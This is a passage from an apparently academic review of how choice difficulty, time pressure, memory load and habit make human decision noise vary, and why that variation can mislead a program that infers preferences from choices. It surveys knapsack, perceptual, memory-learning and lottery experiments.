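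A researcher can estimate the missing βs from tasks with known answers if easy and hard problems are measured separately. Suppose customers choose plans for a stranger, with a known value gap of 1, and get 95% of the easy comparisons and 62% of the hard ones right. The program can infer β = 3 and β = 0.5, divide the log odds for X and Y by these numbers, and recover the true values of 1 and 1.5. This works if people make the same errors when they choose for themselves. Witzig's experiment gives some support for that, since the sums shifted choices similarly in both tasks. But the sums affected confidence and response times more when participants compared numbers than when they decided whether to give money away, so people may make the two kinds of decision somewhat differently.

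A formula for difficulty can do the same job without a separate task. Shubatt and Yang divide the value gap by the sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring which option each difference favours. In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, plan B saves the customer $11.30 compared with A. The two plans differ by 5 cents in monthly fees and $11.35 in data charges, a total of $11.40, so the ratio is 0.99. Plan C saves the same amount, but its differences from A are $21.05 and $32.35, a total of $53.40, so the ratio is 0.21. The model predicts more errors when the ratio is lower.

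Because the same weights on fees and data determine both the savings and the difficulty, the program doesn't need a free β for each pair. Shubatt and Yang prove that choices between pairs are then enough to identify both the weights and the effect of the ratio on errors. The proof assumes that the formula correctly describes what makes a comparison hard. The basic formula doesn't allow for some features being harder to trade off than others for reasons unrelated to their weight.

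The company could also offer X and Y side by side. The gap between them is 0.5, so if β = 1 for that comparison, 62% of customers would choose Y. Learning which plan is better from this comparison only requires assuming that most customers choose the better one. But a program can still rank the plans wrongly if it fits all three comparisons together with β = 1 for everything. With equal numbers of each comparison, it estimates X's value at 1.51 and Y's at 1.47, even though most customers who saw both chose Y. Comparing every pair directly also becomes a lot of work, since a thousand options make nearly half a million pairs.

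Comparing people who share a goal but differ in skill provides another clue. If accountants find both plans easy to judge, with β = 3, then 99% of them will accept Y and 95% will accept X, which is the correct order. If accountants also want the same things from a phone plan as everyone else, the difference between 99% and 68% must come from difficulty. This inference requires knowing that the goals are the same and which group is better at the task. Data from more ordinary customers would not help, because they all find the same multiplication hard.

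Finally, a researcher can change the value gap by a known amount. If a subsidy makes Y worth 1 more and the log odds of choosing Y rise from 0.75 to 1.25, the softmax rule implies that β is 0.5 and the original gap was 1.5. Gonçalves (2026), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, also proposes using subsidies to infer difficulty, but in that model choices respond more to subsidies when a problem is more complex, whereas under the softmax rule the log odds respond less. One possible explanation is that the softmax rule weakens the effect of the subsidy along with that of every other difference in value, while people who can't tell which plan is better may choose the subsidized one because the subsidy is easy to see. A program would need evidence of which way people respond before it could infer anything about difficulty.

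### Response times

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to rank options without assuming that choices between every pair are equally noisy. In their model, the gap between two options feels larger on some occasions than on others, and people decide faster when it does.

For the phone plans, their method relies on the noise being symmetric, so that the gap feels more than twice its true size exactly as often as it feels negative. Customers refuse when it feels negative, so the program can count these cases. About 5% refuse X, so for another 5% the gap feels more than twice its true size, and these customers accept fastest. For Y, 32% refuse, so the corresponding group is the fastest 32 of every 68 who accept, or 47% of them.

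The program therefore looks up how long the slowest person in each of these fast groups took. Suppose a decision takes 1/d seconds when the gap feels like d. The slowest person then takes 0.5 seconds for X, whose doubled gap is 2, and 0.33 seconds for Y, whose doubled gap is 3. The larger gap produces the shorter time, so the program correctly ranks Y first. It doesn't need to be given the rule that turns gaps into times, as long as the same rule holds for both plans.

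That condition is likely to fail when the plans differ in difficulty. In this example, the median customer who accepts takes 0.97 seconds for X and 0.35 seconds for Y, so the model predicts that the harder decision, Y, is usually quicker. But Shubatt and Yang found that people took longer to compare phone plans when the comparison was more difficult, even after accounting for the value gap. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) also finds that chess players' decision times depend on the complexity of the position as well as on the gap between moves. If the multiplication makes every decision about Y take twice as long, the 0.33 seconds becomes 0.67, and the program ranks X first again.

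Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recognise that difficulty can vary for reasons other than the value gap, so they let the noise differ between pairs. But they use one rule for response times throughout. They say that separating decision time from the time people spend reading and deliberating is a challenge for future work.

Another of their results avoids the problem by comparing times only within a pair. If, at every moment, more people have already chosen Y than have chosen the old plan, then Y is better on average, whatever the shape of the noise and however slow everyone is. But this result can't rank X against Y unless people choose directly between them, and it assumes that the noise averages out to zero. If most customers see the high monthly fee and mistakenly reject Y at once, refusals will be ahead from the start, and the test will wrongly rank the old plan above Y.

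Slow responses are not a reliable sign of difficulty either. Gonçalves shows that if people can tell in advance how hard a problem is and adjust their effort, they spend the most time on moderately difficult problems. They solve the easy ones quickly and give up quickly on the hardest.

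## Experiments on calculation and search

Puzzles are good for testing whether extra computation causes extra errors, because a computer can work out the right answer and exactly how much worse a wrong one is. Several experiments use the knapsack problem, in which a person tries to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. It resembles shopping on a budget, with weights in place of prices.

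### A knapsack that defeats the obvious method

Suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are four items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $13 | $2.17 |
| B | 5 kg | $10 | $2.00 |
| C | 5 kg | $9 | $1.80 |
| D | 4 kg | $5 | $1.25 |

The obvious method, which computer scientists call the greedy algorithm, is to keep adding the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. A person using it takes A, has no room for B or C, and adds D. The bag is then full and worth $18. But B and C together also weigh 10 kg and are worth $19. To find this set, a person who started with A has to take it out, even though it looked like the best item.

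If C is worth $7 instead, the greedy algorithm still picks A and D, which is now the best set because B and C are worth only $17. The best set beats the runner-up by $1 in both versions. Four sets fill the bag so that nothing more fits. With β = 1, the softmax rule picks the best one 72% of the time when C is worth $9 and 70% when C is worth $7. A fixed-noise model therefore predicts slightly fewer mistakes on the $9 version, where the greedy algorithm fails.

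A measure called Sahni-k does distinguish them. It is the number of items a solver must choose by trial and error before the greedy algorithm can fill the rest of the bag correctly. When C is worth $7, k is 0. When C is worth $9, k is 1, because a solver who starts with B will then add C.

### Success rates on hard knapsacks

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts of up to four minutes at each. Participants found the best set of items in 37% of attempts, ranging from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. They succeeded less often when Sahni-k, a measure of a problem's difficulty, was higher. An earlier experiment with 124 people found the same relationship, but it used the same eight problems, so it is better evidence that the result applies to other people than that it applies to other knapsack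 problems.

Participants tended to begin with the items that had the most value for their weight, as the greedy algorithm does. When they removed an item, it was usually one they had added recently. Someone with these habits would find it hard to give up item A.

However, this experiment doesn't isolate difficulty. Participants earned more the closer they came to the best value, and on average they reached 97.4% of it. They came closest on the problems where they found the best set least often. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people put more effort into harder problems. Alternatively, those problems may have had more sets of nearly equal value, in which case the softmax rule alone would predict the extra failures.

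Success also fell as the number of items grew, but a fixed-noise model can explain that because each added option is another one a person could choose by mistake. In such a model with β = 1, a person picks an option worth 2 more than each of its rivals 88% of the time against one rival and 45% against nine.

### Equal pay for easy and hard problems

*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that avoid both problems by asking yes-or-no questions. In the knapsack version, participants had 25 seconds to decide whether any set of items within the weight limit was worth at least a target amount. Every problem had six items, and every correct answer paid 0.70 Australian dollars.

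The difficulty of such a question depends largely on the target. In the example with C worth $9, a target of $10 is easy because B alone reaches it, and a target of $30 is easy because no set comes close. Targets of $19 and $20 are harder. For $19 a person has to find the one set that works, and for $20 they have to rule out every set.

The researchers used this idea to measure hardness without assuming that people follow any particular algorithm. One measure, typical-case complexity, comes from generating many random problems with similar ratios of target to total value and of weight limit to total weight. If the answer is yes for nearly all of them, or for nearly none, they are usually easy. Computer algorithms take longest, on average, when the answer is yes for about half. This measure doesn't require solving the particular problem, but it describes only the average problem of that kind.

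Another measure, instance complexity, describes a single problem. It is the distance between the target and the best achievable value, divided by the total value of all the items. The four items in the example are together worth $37, so a target of $10 has a score of 9/37, or 0.24, and a target of $20 has a score of 1/37, or 0.03. Despite the name, a lower score means a harder problem.

Franco and colleagues also tested two other tasks. In the traveling salesperson problem, 23 people judged whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length. In a logic puzzle, 24 people judged whether some setting of five on-off variables would light every bulb on the screen. Participants were less accurate on problems with high typical-case complexity in all three tasks. The average accuracies and the estimated effects imply roughly these figures:

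| Task | Pay per correct answer (Australian dollars) | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems | β on easy problems ÷ β on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 0.70 | 92% | 75% | 2.2 |
| Traveling salesperson | 0.30 | 96% | 74% | 3.0 |
| Logic puzzle | 0.60 | 95% | 79% | 2.2 |

A correct answer paid the same on easy and hard problems within each task, so the softmax rule can fit the difference only if β changes. A fixed-noise learner without information about the pay would infer that participants cared less than half as much about being right on the hard problems. A habit of answering yes cannot explain the result, because yes was the correct answer to half of the hard problems, and participants did about equally well when the answer was clearly yes and when it was clearly no.

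Participants earned nothing extra for a greater distance from the target, so that distance was not a value gap, and a defender of fixed noise could not use it as one to explain the hard problems as close calls. A program that predicted errors from the distance would be using a feature of the problem other than its rewards, which is what difficulty-dependent noise means.

Instance complexity explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between traveling salesperson problems and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between logic puzzles. Every logic puzzle whose answer is yes has an instance complexity of zero, so the measure can't explain differences in accuracy among them. Participants were more accurate on those puzzles when there were more solutions.

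### Puzzles against the clock

An experimenter can also make the best option harder to find by allowing less time. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) showed 30 people six patches of black and white dots and asked them to color three central dots so that every patch matched in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible colorings was right. After practicing on four puzzles, participants saw each for 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing the time limit in advance.

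Ortega and Stocker fitted a model that Ortega and Braun had derived from a penalty on information. In this model, thinking moves a person away from a default policy. For each person, they used one default policy, one set of values for the eight answers to each puzzle, and a separate β for each time limit. The model fitted well, and β rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the time limit.

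The model has about 40 adjustable parameters per person to fit 105 independent choice probabilities, so a good fit alone is not surprising. But it makes the demanding assumption that extra time multiplies all of a person's values by the same factor and changes nothing else. The results suggest that noise can depend on how much computation people have time for while choices still follow a softmax form within each time limit.

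Removing the default policy also worsened the fit, raising its average error from 0.035 to 0.050 bits. When people ran short of time, they fell back on answers that had often been right before rather than choosing evenly among all eight.

Such habits can mislead a preference learner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that habit alone would make a person pick the worse of two options 80% of the time, and that β times the value gap is 1. They will pick the better option only 40% of the time, and a program that ignores the habit will infer that they prefer the worse one. If they have enough time for β to double, they will pick the better option 65% of the time, and the program will infer that they prefer it.

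The experiment appears to contain a real case of misattribution. The test included a fifth puzzle that participants had not practiced, one of the familiar puzzles with its colors inverted. The model inferred comparatively flat values for its eight answers, as if participants hardly minded which one they gave. Participants had the same reason to solve this puzzle as the others, since failing more than six trials in a block meant repeating the block, but they had not learned the answer.

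However, each person saw this puzzle only 15 times, or about five times per time limit. Ortega and Stocker added one to every count before computing frequencies. This adds eight artificial choices for every five real ones and would make the values look closer together than they were.

### Thinking for longer

People spend longer on harder problems when they can. Franco and colleagues let participants set their own pace, within a time limit, in the traveling salesperson task and the logic puzzle. They spent about 5 seconds longer on the hard traveling salesperson problems and 16 seconds longer on the hard logic puzzles, but were still less accurate on both.

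The time limits may be partly responsible, since participants used an average of 32 of the 40 available seconds on each traveling salesperson problem. But Murawski and Bossaerts' participants nearly always stopped before their four-minute limit, after just under three minutes on average, even though most attempts had failed. One reason may be that people can't tell when they have found the answer. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt at a problem, 31% missed it on their second.

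More effort is not always more effective. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people stimulant drugs before a knapsack task. The drugs made participants work longer and try more moves, but each unit of effort achieved less, apparently because they searched more randomly. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* finds that slower decisions are worse on average, even after accounting for measured complexity and time pressure.

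In *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, a review of two decades of research, Bossaerts (2026) concludes that people do not seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard problem deserves. Early brain signals do not track how hard a problem is, and the extra time people spend on hard problems probably comes from getting stuck. This matters for Gonçalves's prediction that people give up quickly on the hardest problems, which depends on their recognizing the difficulty early.

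Since extra time raised β in the timed puzzles, people would probably make even more mistakes on hard problems if they didn't slow down. But β rose only with the logarithm of time, so doubling the time from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds helped about as much as doubling it from 2.5 to 5. A few extra seconds on a problem that already takes half a minute may not help much.

### Getting close to the best answer

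Participants in Murawski and Bossaerts' experiment earned an average of 97.4% of the best possible value, but filling the bag at random would have earned 85.3%. The high average therefore seems to give only limited support to the idea that these errors may be harmless because people use shortcuts that bring them close to the best answer.

Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, compared people's performance on three routing problems that differ in how hard they are to approximate. For some hard problems, a fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a chosen percentage of the best. For others, such as a traveling salesperson problem with arbitrary distances between cities, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed multiple of the best unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Participants' answers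 were further from the best on the problems that are harder to approximate in theory, but still much better than those from random search.

Even a choice close to the best in value may not help a preference learner. In the example with C worth $9, the greedy bag is worth 95% of the best one but shares no items with it. A program given only the items the person packed would infer a preference for A and D.

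### Newer measures and ordinary choices

*Quantifying the computational hardness of optimal decision-making* (Franco, 2024) describes an online knapsack experiment that used fitness landscape analysis, which studies how a solution's value changes as a solver moves between neighboring solutions. According to *Carsten Murawski's research overview* (Murawski, 2026), measures from this analysis predict people's decision times and accuracy more finely than typical-case complexity does. The overview also reports a 2025 study in which people's beliefs were less accurate when updating them on new evidence took more computation.

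None of these measures describes how people solve the problems. A person who relied on the greedy algorithm would always be right when the answer to a knapsack question was no, because they would say yes only after finding a set that reached the target. But Franco and colleagues found that hardness affected accuracy even on those questions, and they infer that people rule out whole groups of options by logic. The measures also give each problem the same score for everybody. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026), in *Complex for Whom?*, argue that people perceive the same problem differently, and that a puzzling average can come from one group who approach it in a particular way.

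Murawski describes experiments in which acute stress or a memory task made knapsack decisions worse at every level of hardness, so even a β matched to the problem may be wrong for someone who is tired or under pressure.

Mistakes can also cluster in ways the softmax rule does not predict. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports two experiments, with 40 and 220 people, in which participants had to work out abstract rules. Harder problems took longer and produced a wider variety of answers, but people who got them wrong often gave the same wrong answer because they had misunderstood the puzzle's rule in the same way. No value of β can reproduce that pattern, because when a puzzle has one right answer and every other answer is equally wrong, softmax makes all the wrong answers equally likely.

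Most of this evidence comes from a few dozen young adults solving randomly generated puzzles. Murawski reports an experiment closer to ordinary life, in which people had to identify the better of two credit cards with features taken from real offers. Their accuracy fell almost to chance in the harder cases, and neither inattention nor a lack of financial literacy explained the drop.

Murawski concludes that such findings make any estimate of preferences from choices problematic. That seems too strong for the knapsack questions, where people still got about three-quarters of the hard ones right, and a program given the lower β could correct for it. The correction stops being practical when choices are close to chance. If 52 of 100 people choose the better card, the log odds are 0.08 with a margin of error of about 0.4, and dividing by a small β magnifies both by the same factor.

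## Experiments on perception and memory

Puzzles make a choice harder by adding calculation. Other experiments make it harder by giving people more evidence to combine, screens that look more alike, or more to remember, while keeping the reward for a correct answer the same. A fixed-noise model predicts no extra errors from these changes.

### Adding up weak evidence

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) asked where mistakes arise when people combine several weak clues. Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second. In the simpler version, all the cards in a sequence came from one of two decks. Pink-deck cards tended to tilt 45 degrees to one side of vertical and blue-deck cards 45 degrees to the other, but the tilts varied so much that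 a single card was only weak evidence of which deck it came from. After the last card, participants said which deck they had seen and then learned the correct answer.

A perfect reasoner would score each card and add up the scores to get the logarithm of the odds that the deck is pink. With the spread of tilts in this experiment, a card's score is sin(2 × tilt), counting tilts toward the pink direction as positive. A card at 45 degrees scores 1, which by itself makes the pink deck 73% likely. A card at 15 degrees scores 0.5, and a vertical card scores 0.

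Noise can enter at three stages. Sensory noise affects how a person sees each tilt, and inference noise affects how they score the cards or add up the scores. Selection noise affects only the answer they choose once they have the total. Drugowitsch and colleagues describe selection noise with a softmax rule, so it corresponds to the noise in a fixed-noise model.

Varying the number of cards separates selection noise from the other two kinds, because a person selects an answer once per sequence but has to see and score every card. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cards total 1 in favor of pink. With selection noise alone, the error rate is the same whether that total came from 2 cards or 16. With inference noise alone, at a standard deviation of 0.5 per card, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 for 2 cards and 2 for 16, so the person answers "pink" 92% of the time in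 the first case and 69% in the second. The total determines how likely pink is to be correct, so the value gap is the same in both cases and only the difficulty differs.

Participants were more accurate on longer sequences, because more cards carry more evidence. The researchers also compared participants with a perfect reasoner who saw the same cards, and found that the variance of the noise rose almost in proportion to the number of cards. Selection noise cannot produce this increase, and measuring accuracy alone would miss it and make long sequences seem easier.

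Sensory noise could, so a second experiment measured it directly. On half of the trials, a tone told participants to judge only the last card. They could distinguish tilts of about 2.4 degrees. To blame the mistakes on full sequences entirely on poor vision, that threshold would have to be about 21 degrees. A model with all three kinds of noise divided the variance as follows:

| Source of noise | First experiment (22 people) | Second experiment (17 people) |
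|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Inference | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Selection | 5.5% | 3.2% |

These are shares of the variance, not of the mistakes. When the researchers simulated the first experiment with one kind of noise at a time, inference noise produced a worse answer than the perfect reasoner's on 13% of trials, and selection noise did so on 3%.

This may help explain why the softmax rule often fits well. If every problem in an experiment has the same number of clues, inference noise is equally large on every trial and looks just like selection noise. A β fitted to sequences of 4 cards would describe those sequences well but be too high for sequences of 16.

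The review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) notes that a consistent but faulty method of calculating might also explain such results. Drugowitsch and colleagues tested this by showing a third group the same sequences more than once without telling them. Someone with a faulty method would repeat the same mistakes, while someone with a noisy one would often change their answer. About one-third of the variability was consistent and two-thirds was random. A program could allow for the random part by assuming a lower β for longer sequences.

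The consistent part needs a different correction. For example, participants gave too much weight to the most recent cards. If people do the same when they hear about a phone plan, a customer who hears its drawbacks last will seem to dislike it more than one who hears them first.

People may also be unaware of inference noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) had people judge the average tilt of a group of striped patterns in six experiments. They argue that people allow for noise in what they see but not for the noise they add when combining conflicting evidence. If so, asking people how confident they are will not reveal this kind of difficulty.

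### Screens that look alike

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) tested the effect of similarity more directly. The Shannon cost of information implies that similarity makes no difference when payoffs are equal, as the earlier example with red and blue dots showed. Dean and Neligh found that this prediction fails. According to Zhang, the evidence comes from their fourth experiment, a perceptual task in which people behaved differently in situations with identical payoffs. The cost function that fitted best was a generalization of the Shannon cost. Like Hébert and Woodford's neighborhood-based cost, it makes some situations harder to tell apart than others, and it allows a more flexible response to incentives.

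The effect of similarity is direct evidence against fixed noise. A program that assumed fixed noise and had no information about the screens would infer that people care less about being right when the colors are nearly balanced.

Estimates of β depend on how people's choices respond to incentives. In the earlier phone plan example, a subsidy of 1 raised the log odds from 0.75 to 1.25. Under the softmax rule, which makes the log odds proportional to the value gap, this implied an original gap of 1.5. If the log odds were proportional to the square root of the gap instead, the same figures would imply an original gap of 0.56. A researcher who uses subsidies to measure β therefore has to test more than one size of subsidy.

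Dean and Neligh's 2017 version of the paper also reports that people changed their level of attention when the incentives changed, which contradicts random utility models with fixed attention. These include the random-error model from which the softmax rule is usually derived.

### Learning two to six pictures

Memory can fail even when the options are easy to see and there is nothing to calculate. In *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, Collins and Frank (2012) had 79 people learn which of three keys went with each of several pictures. Each block had between two and six familiar pictures that were easy to tell apart, such as a cat and a cow. After each key press, participants saw whether it was correct, and this feedback was always accurate.

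A correct press earned the same feedback in every block, and participants saw each picture about as often in large sets as in small ones. Set size mainly changed how much they had to remember and for how long. A picture reappeared at most 3 trials later in a set of two, but could reappear 11 trials later in a set of six.

Someone with perfect memory would do equally well with any number of pictures. By trying a new key after each mistake, they would be right a third of the time on a picture's first showing, two-thirds of the time on the second, and always from the third onward. Participants came close to this with two pictures. With larger sets, they learned more slowly and made more mistakes. Many later experiments found the same pattern, including work reported in *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* (2026).

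Psychologists often describe such learning with a running estimate of each key's value. After a press, the estimate moves toward the reward the person received by a fraction of the distance, called the learning rate. This simple model does not include forgetting, and it uses a softmax rule with a fixed β to turn the estimates into choices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who have found the correct key for a picture press it again at the next showing 95% of the time in a set of two and 60% of the time in a set of six. Let a correct press be worth 1, let every estimate start at 0, and let β = 8. After one success, the probability of pressing the correct key again is

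exp(8 × learning rate) / (exp(8 × learning rate) + 2).

The model matches the two percentages only if the learning rate is 0.45 in the small set and 0.14 in the large one, which implies that people learned about a third as much from the same success in the large set. But they could have learned the answer immediately in both sets and forgotten it more often in the large one.

A preference learner with β = 1 would wrongly infer that the correct key was worth 3.6 more than each wrong key in the small set but only 1.1 more in the large set, although the reward was the same in both.

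Collins and Frank let the learning rate vary with the number of pictures by using a separate learner for each set size. They considered this implausible, and it still missed patterns that a model with limited working memory captured. One likely reason is that the separate learners don't account for how long ago a picture last appeared. They make the same prediction for two pictures with the same record of successes, even if one appeared a moment ago and the other ten trials ago.

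Researchers can also mistake forgetting for slow learning in real people. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* (2023) links age to faster forgetting that "gives the appearance of learning deficits".

Similarity also makes remembering harder. In *Lowered inter-stimulus discriminability hurts incremental contributions to learning* (2023), participants learned sets of three or six pictures, some of which looked alike. They learned more slowly in the larger sets, especially when the pictures were similar. In one experiment, they also took a test after a task designed to clear their short-term memory. Their accuracy fell more for pictures from the small sets, so the effect of set size on errors depends on when people are tested. Participants had probably relied more on short-term memory to learn the small sets.

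### Mistakes that become habits

A program could not fully correct for memory load just by assuming a lower β when there is more to remember, according to *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025), which reanalyzes seven datasets covering 594 people.

Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Each picture had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from a mistake should avoid the key they have already tried. Participants did this when there were few pictures. When there were six, they were about as likely to choose a wrong key they had tried often as one they had tried less, in four of the five datasets with sets of six. In two datasets, mistakes late in learning were more often repeats.

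Extra noise can make people choose at random among the wrong keys, but it also makes them miss the correct one. Collins points out that enough noise to explain the pattern of mistakes would have made people much less accurate than they were.

The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit. In this model, people use working memory to learn quickly from both successes and mistakes, but it holds little and fades fast. The habit strengthens whenever a person presses a key for a picture, even if the key is wrong. The habit never improves choices on its own, but if people remember enough to press the correct key more often than the others, it comes to favor that key. Collins simulated this in a simple choice between two options and found that the habit could look just like gradual learning about rewards.

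As in the timed puzzles, a preference learner can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose someone happened to try one wrong key early on, and now presses it 30% of the time, the correct key 60% of the time, and the other wrong key 10% of the time. Both wrong keys are worth nothing. With β = 1, the softmax rule implies that the person values the first wrong key 1.1 more than the second. Changing β changes this difference, but no positive β removes it.

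Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) kept gradual reward learning in their model but used response times to separate it from memory. In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, they analyzed data from 255 people who had learned sets of two to five pictures. Both processes usually lead people to press the same key, so it is hard to tell from choices alone which one was responsible. But if people rely on gradual learning, their responses should also speed up gradually.

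The researchers compared two models that both included working memory. One used a softmax rule and fitted only the choices. The other also fitted response times, treating a decision as a race in which the first key to gather enough support wins. The choice-only model gave a higher learning rate. To find out which estimate was better, the researchers looked at a later test in which participants chose which of the pictures from different blocks had earned more rewards. By then, too much time had passed for working memory to help.

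Among the healthy participants, the choice-only model overpredicted accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, while the model with response times underpredicted it by about 2. The choice-only model's predictions were also overconfident. When it predicted that people would choose a picture 88% of the time, they chose it closer to 79% of the time, based on the slope the researchers estimated. Adding a memory component to a softmax model therefore does not guarantee the right learning rate, and this model made gradual learning look too fast.

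Collins found no evidence of gradual reward learning, but Bera and colleagues could not reproduce their data without it. However, they compared slow reward learning only with no such learning, not with a habit that serves a similar function. The evidence against the simplest model is stronger than the evidence for either replacement. In a large dataset on learning from rewards, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also found that successful models need flexible memories of the past as well as running estimates of value.

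### Policy complexity

Set-size effects may reflect a limit on how much information people can use, as *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* suggests about Collins and Frank's results. One measure of that information is policy complexity, the mutual information between situations and actions. It is high when a person reliably acts differently in different situations.

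Suppose four equally common pictures each have a different correct key. Someone who always presses the correct key has a policy complexity of 2 bits. Someone who presses the same key every time has a complexity of 0, because their action does not depend on the picture. Getting 80% right, with the mistakes spread evenly, takes 0.96 bits. Raising accuracy from 80% to 100% therefore takes another 1.04 bits, slightly more than raising it from the level of guessing (25%) to 80%.

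The same amount of information gives lower accuracy in a larger set. If every picture has its own key, the highest possible accuracy with 1 bit is:

| Pictures in the set | Bits needed for perfect accuracy | Highest accuracy with 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 81% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 70% |

In *Quantifying the cost of context sensitivity in decision making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) measured how much information people use. They analyzed four experiments with 97 to 153 people each. Two experiments varied the number of pictures, one varied the pause between trials, and one varied the reward.

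People used more complex policies when there were more pictures, when the pauses between trials were longer and when the reward was higher. The effect of the pauses makes sense if recalling the right key takes time, because a slow answer delays the next chance to earn a reward when the next trial starts at once. But in all four experiments, people used less information than would have earned them the most reward, even allowing for the time it took to use it.

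Liu and colleagues explain the shortfall as a mental cost. The cost that fitted best was quadratic:

cost = a × complexity + b × complexity².

The marginal penalty on information is then a + 2b × complexity, which rises as the policy becomes more complex. If a = b = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, the penalty is 0.2 per bit at a complexity of half a bit and 0.3 per bit at one bit. In models where β is the inverse of this penalty, that increase lowers β by a third. Since people used more complex policies in larger sets, their β should be lower there even if a correct answer is worth the same.

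Policy complexity measures the information that goes into each decision, not how many picture-key pairs a person has to remember. Collins and Frank's task had only three keys. If each key is correct for one picture in a set of three, perfect performance has a complexity of 1.58 bits. If each is correct for two pictures in a set of six, the complexity is still 1.58 bits, although the person has twice as many pairs to remember.

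Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*. Always pressing one key and pressing four keys at random both have a policy complexity of 0, but the second may be more demanding because it involves all four actions. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues cite evidence that people respond more slowly when they are less settled on an action, even after accounting for policy complexity.

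Their solution is to add a cost for the uncertainty that remains once the person knows the situation. A new parameter, η, sets the weight of this cost between 0 and 1. The best policy keeps its exponential form:

P(action) is proportional to exp([β × value + log(overall frequency of the action)] / (1 − η)).

This is the standard model when η is 0, and raising η to 0.5 doubles the exponent and makes choices more consistent. If a person uses all actions equally often, the frequency term cancels and choices depend only on β / (1 − η) times the value. A preference learner would then have one more quantity it could not separate from the value gap.

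Garrido-Pérez and colleagues conclude that the standard measure may underestimate the mental effort of choosing. The result is theoretical, and they present no new data to test it. Their model is also harder to fit, because the usual algorithm for finding the best policy is no longer guaranteed to succeed.

### Could people just be trying less?

People might make more mistakes in harder conditions because they care less about being right. If six pictures bore them so much that they value a correct answer less, the value gap has shrunk, and a fixed-noise model that infers a smaller gap would be correct.

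Reduced effort on harder trials is unlikely to explain the errors in the card experiment, because the number of cards varied unpredictably and participants could not decide in advance to ignore long sequences. Drugowitsch and colleagues also estimated random key presses separately, and accuracy did not fall over the session, whereas it would have if participants had been getting tired. Similarly, people cannot know how balanced the colors on a screen are before they look, although they might give up after a glance.

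Boredom is harder to rule out in the picture tasks, because participants saw the whole set at the start of each block. But Bera and colleagues found that people responded more slowly in larger sets from the first trials, before any feedback. In the model, this slowing comes from caution. People waited for more evidence before pressing a key, which they would have little reason to do if they had stopped caring. Accuracy also fell with the number of trials since a picture last appeared, especially in larger sets. General boredom with a block would not explain why people forget some of its pictures more than others.

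Effort probably accounts for part of the set-size effect. Liu and colleagues found that people used more information when the reward was higher, so they had not been using all they could when it was lower. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025) also links dopamine to being less deterred by effort. However, 30 people in one of Collins's datasets performed equally well whether trying to win points or avoid losing them.

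The fixed-noise model fails even if differences in effort explain the errors. Someone may want a correct answer just as much with six pictures as with two, but decide that learning all six is not worth the effort, so β is lower although the value gap is the same. Whether effort explains the errors does matter for anyone who measures β on a practice task, because people may try harder when a decision is important to them.

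Money can also be a poor measure of how much people want to be right. In the reward experiment, Liu and colleagues offered 2.5 cents for most correct answers in one block and 0.025 cents in another. Every other outcome paid 0.024 cents, apart from a penalty for slow responses. A correct choice therefore earned about 2 cents more on average than an incorrect one in the first block, and less than a thousandth of a cent more in the second. People still made an effort in the second block, and the researchers fit the data well by assuming that a correct answer there was worth 75% as much as in the first. If a correct answer were worth only what it paid, people's β would have to be more than a thousand times higher in the second block.

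## Experiments on choices between lotteries, products and delayed payments

Puzzles and memory tasks have correct answers, but most choices that a preference learner has to interpret depend on taste. If someone takes $12 for sure over a 50% chance of $30, nobody else can say whether that was a mistake. To study the difficulty of such choices, researchers therefore need to measure it without knowing which option the person should pick.

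### A difficulty index for lotteries

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, began with a similar task that has a correct answer. They showed 1,148 people sets of lotteries, nearly always pairs, and asked which lottery would have the highest average payout if a computer ran each many times. The bonus for a correct answer was $10 however close the averages were. Across 2,220 problems, the average error rate was 27%.

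They then fitted a formula that predicts a problem's error rate from a handful of lottery features, selected from 46 candidates. People made more mistakes when the payouts were larger or more numerous, when some were losses, and when a probability was itself uncertain. People made fewer mistakes when the lotteries' average payouts were far apart or when one lottery dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. The formula needs only the payouts and probabilities, so anyone can also use it to score lottery choices that depend on taste.

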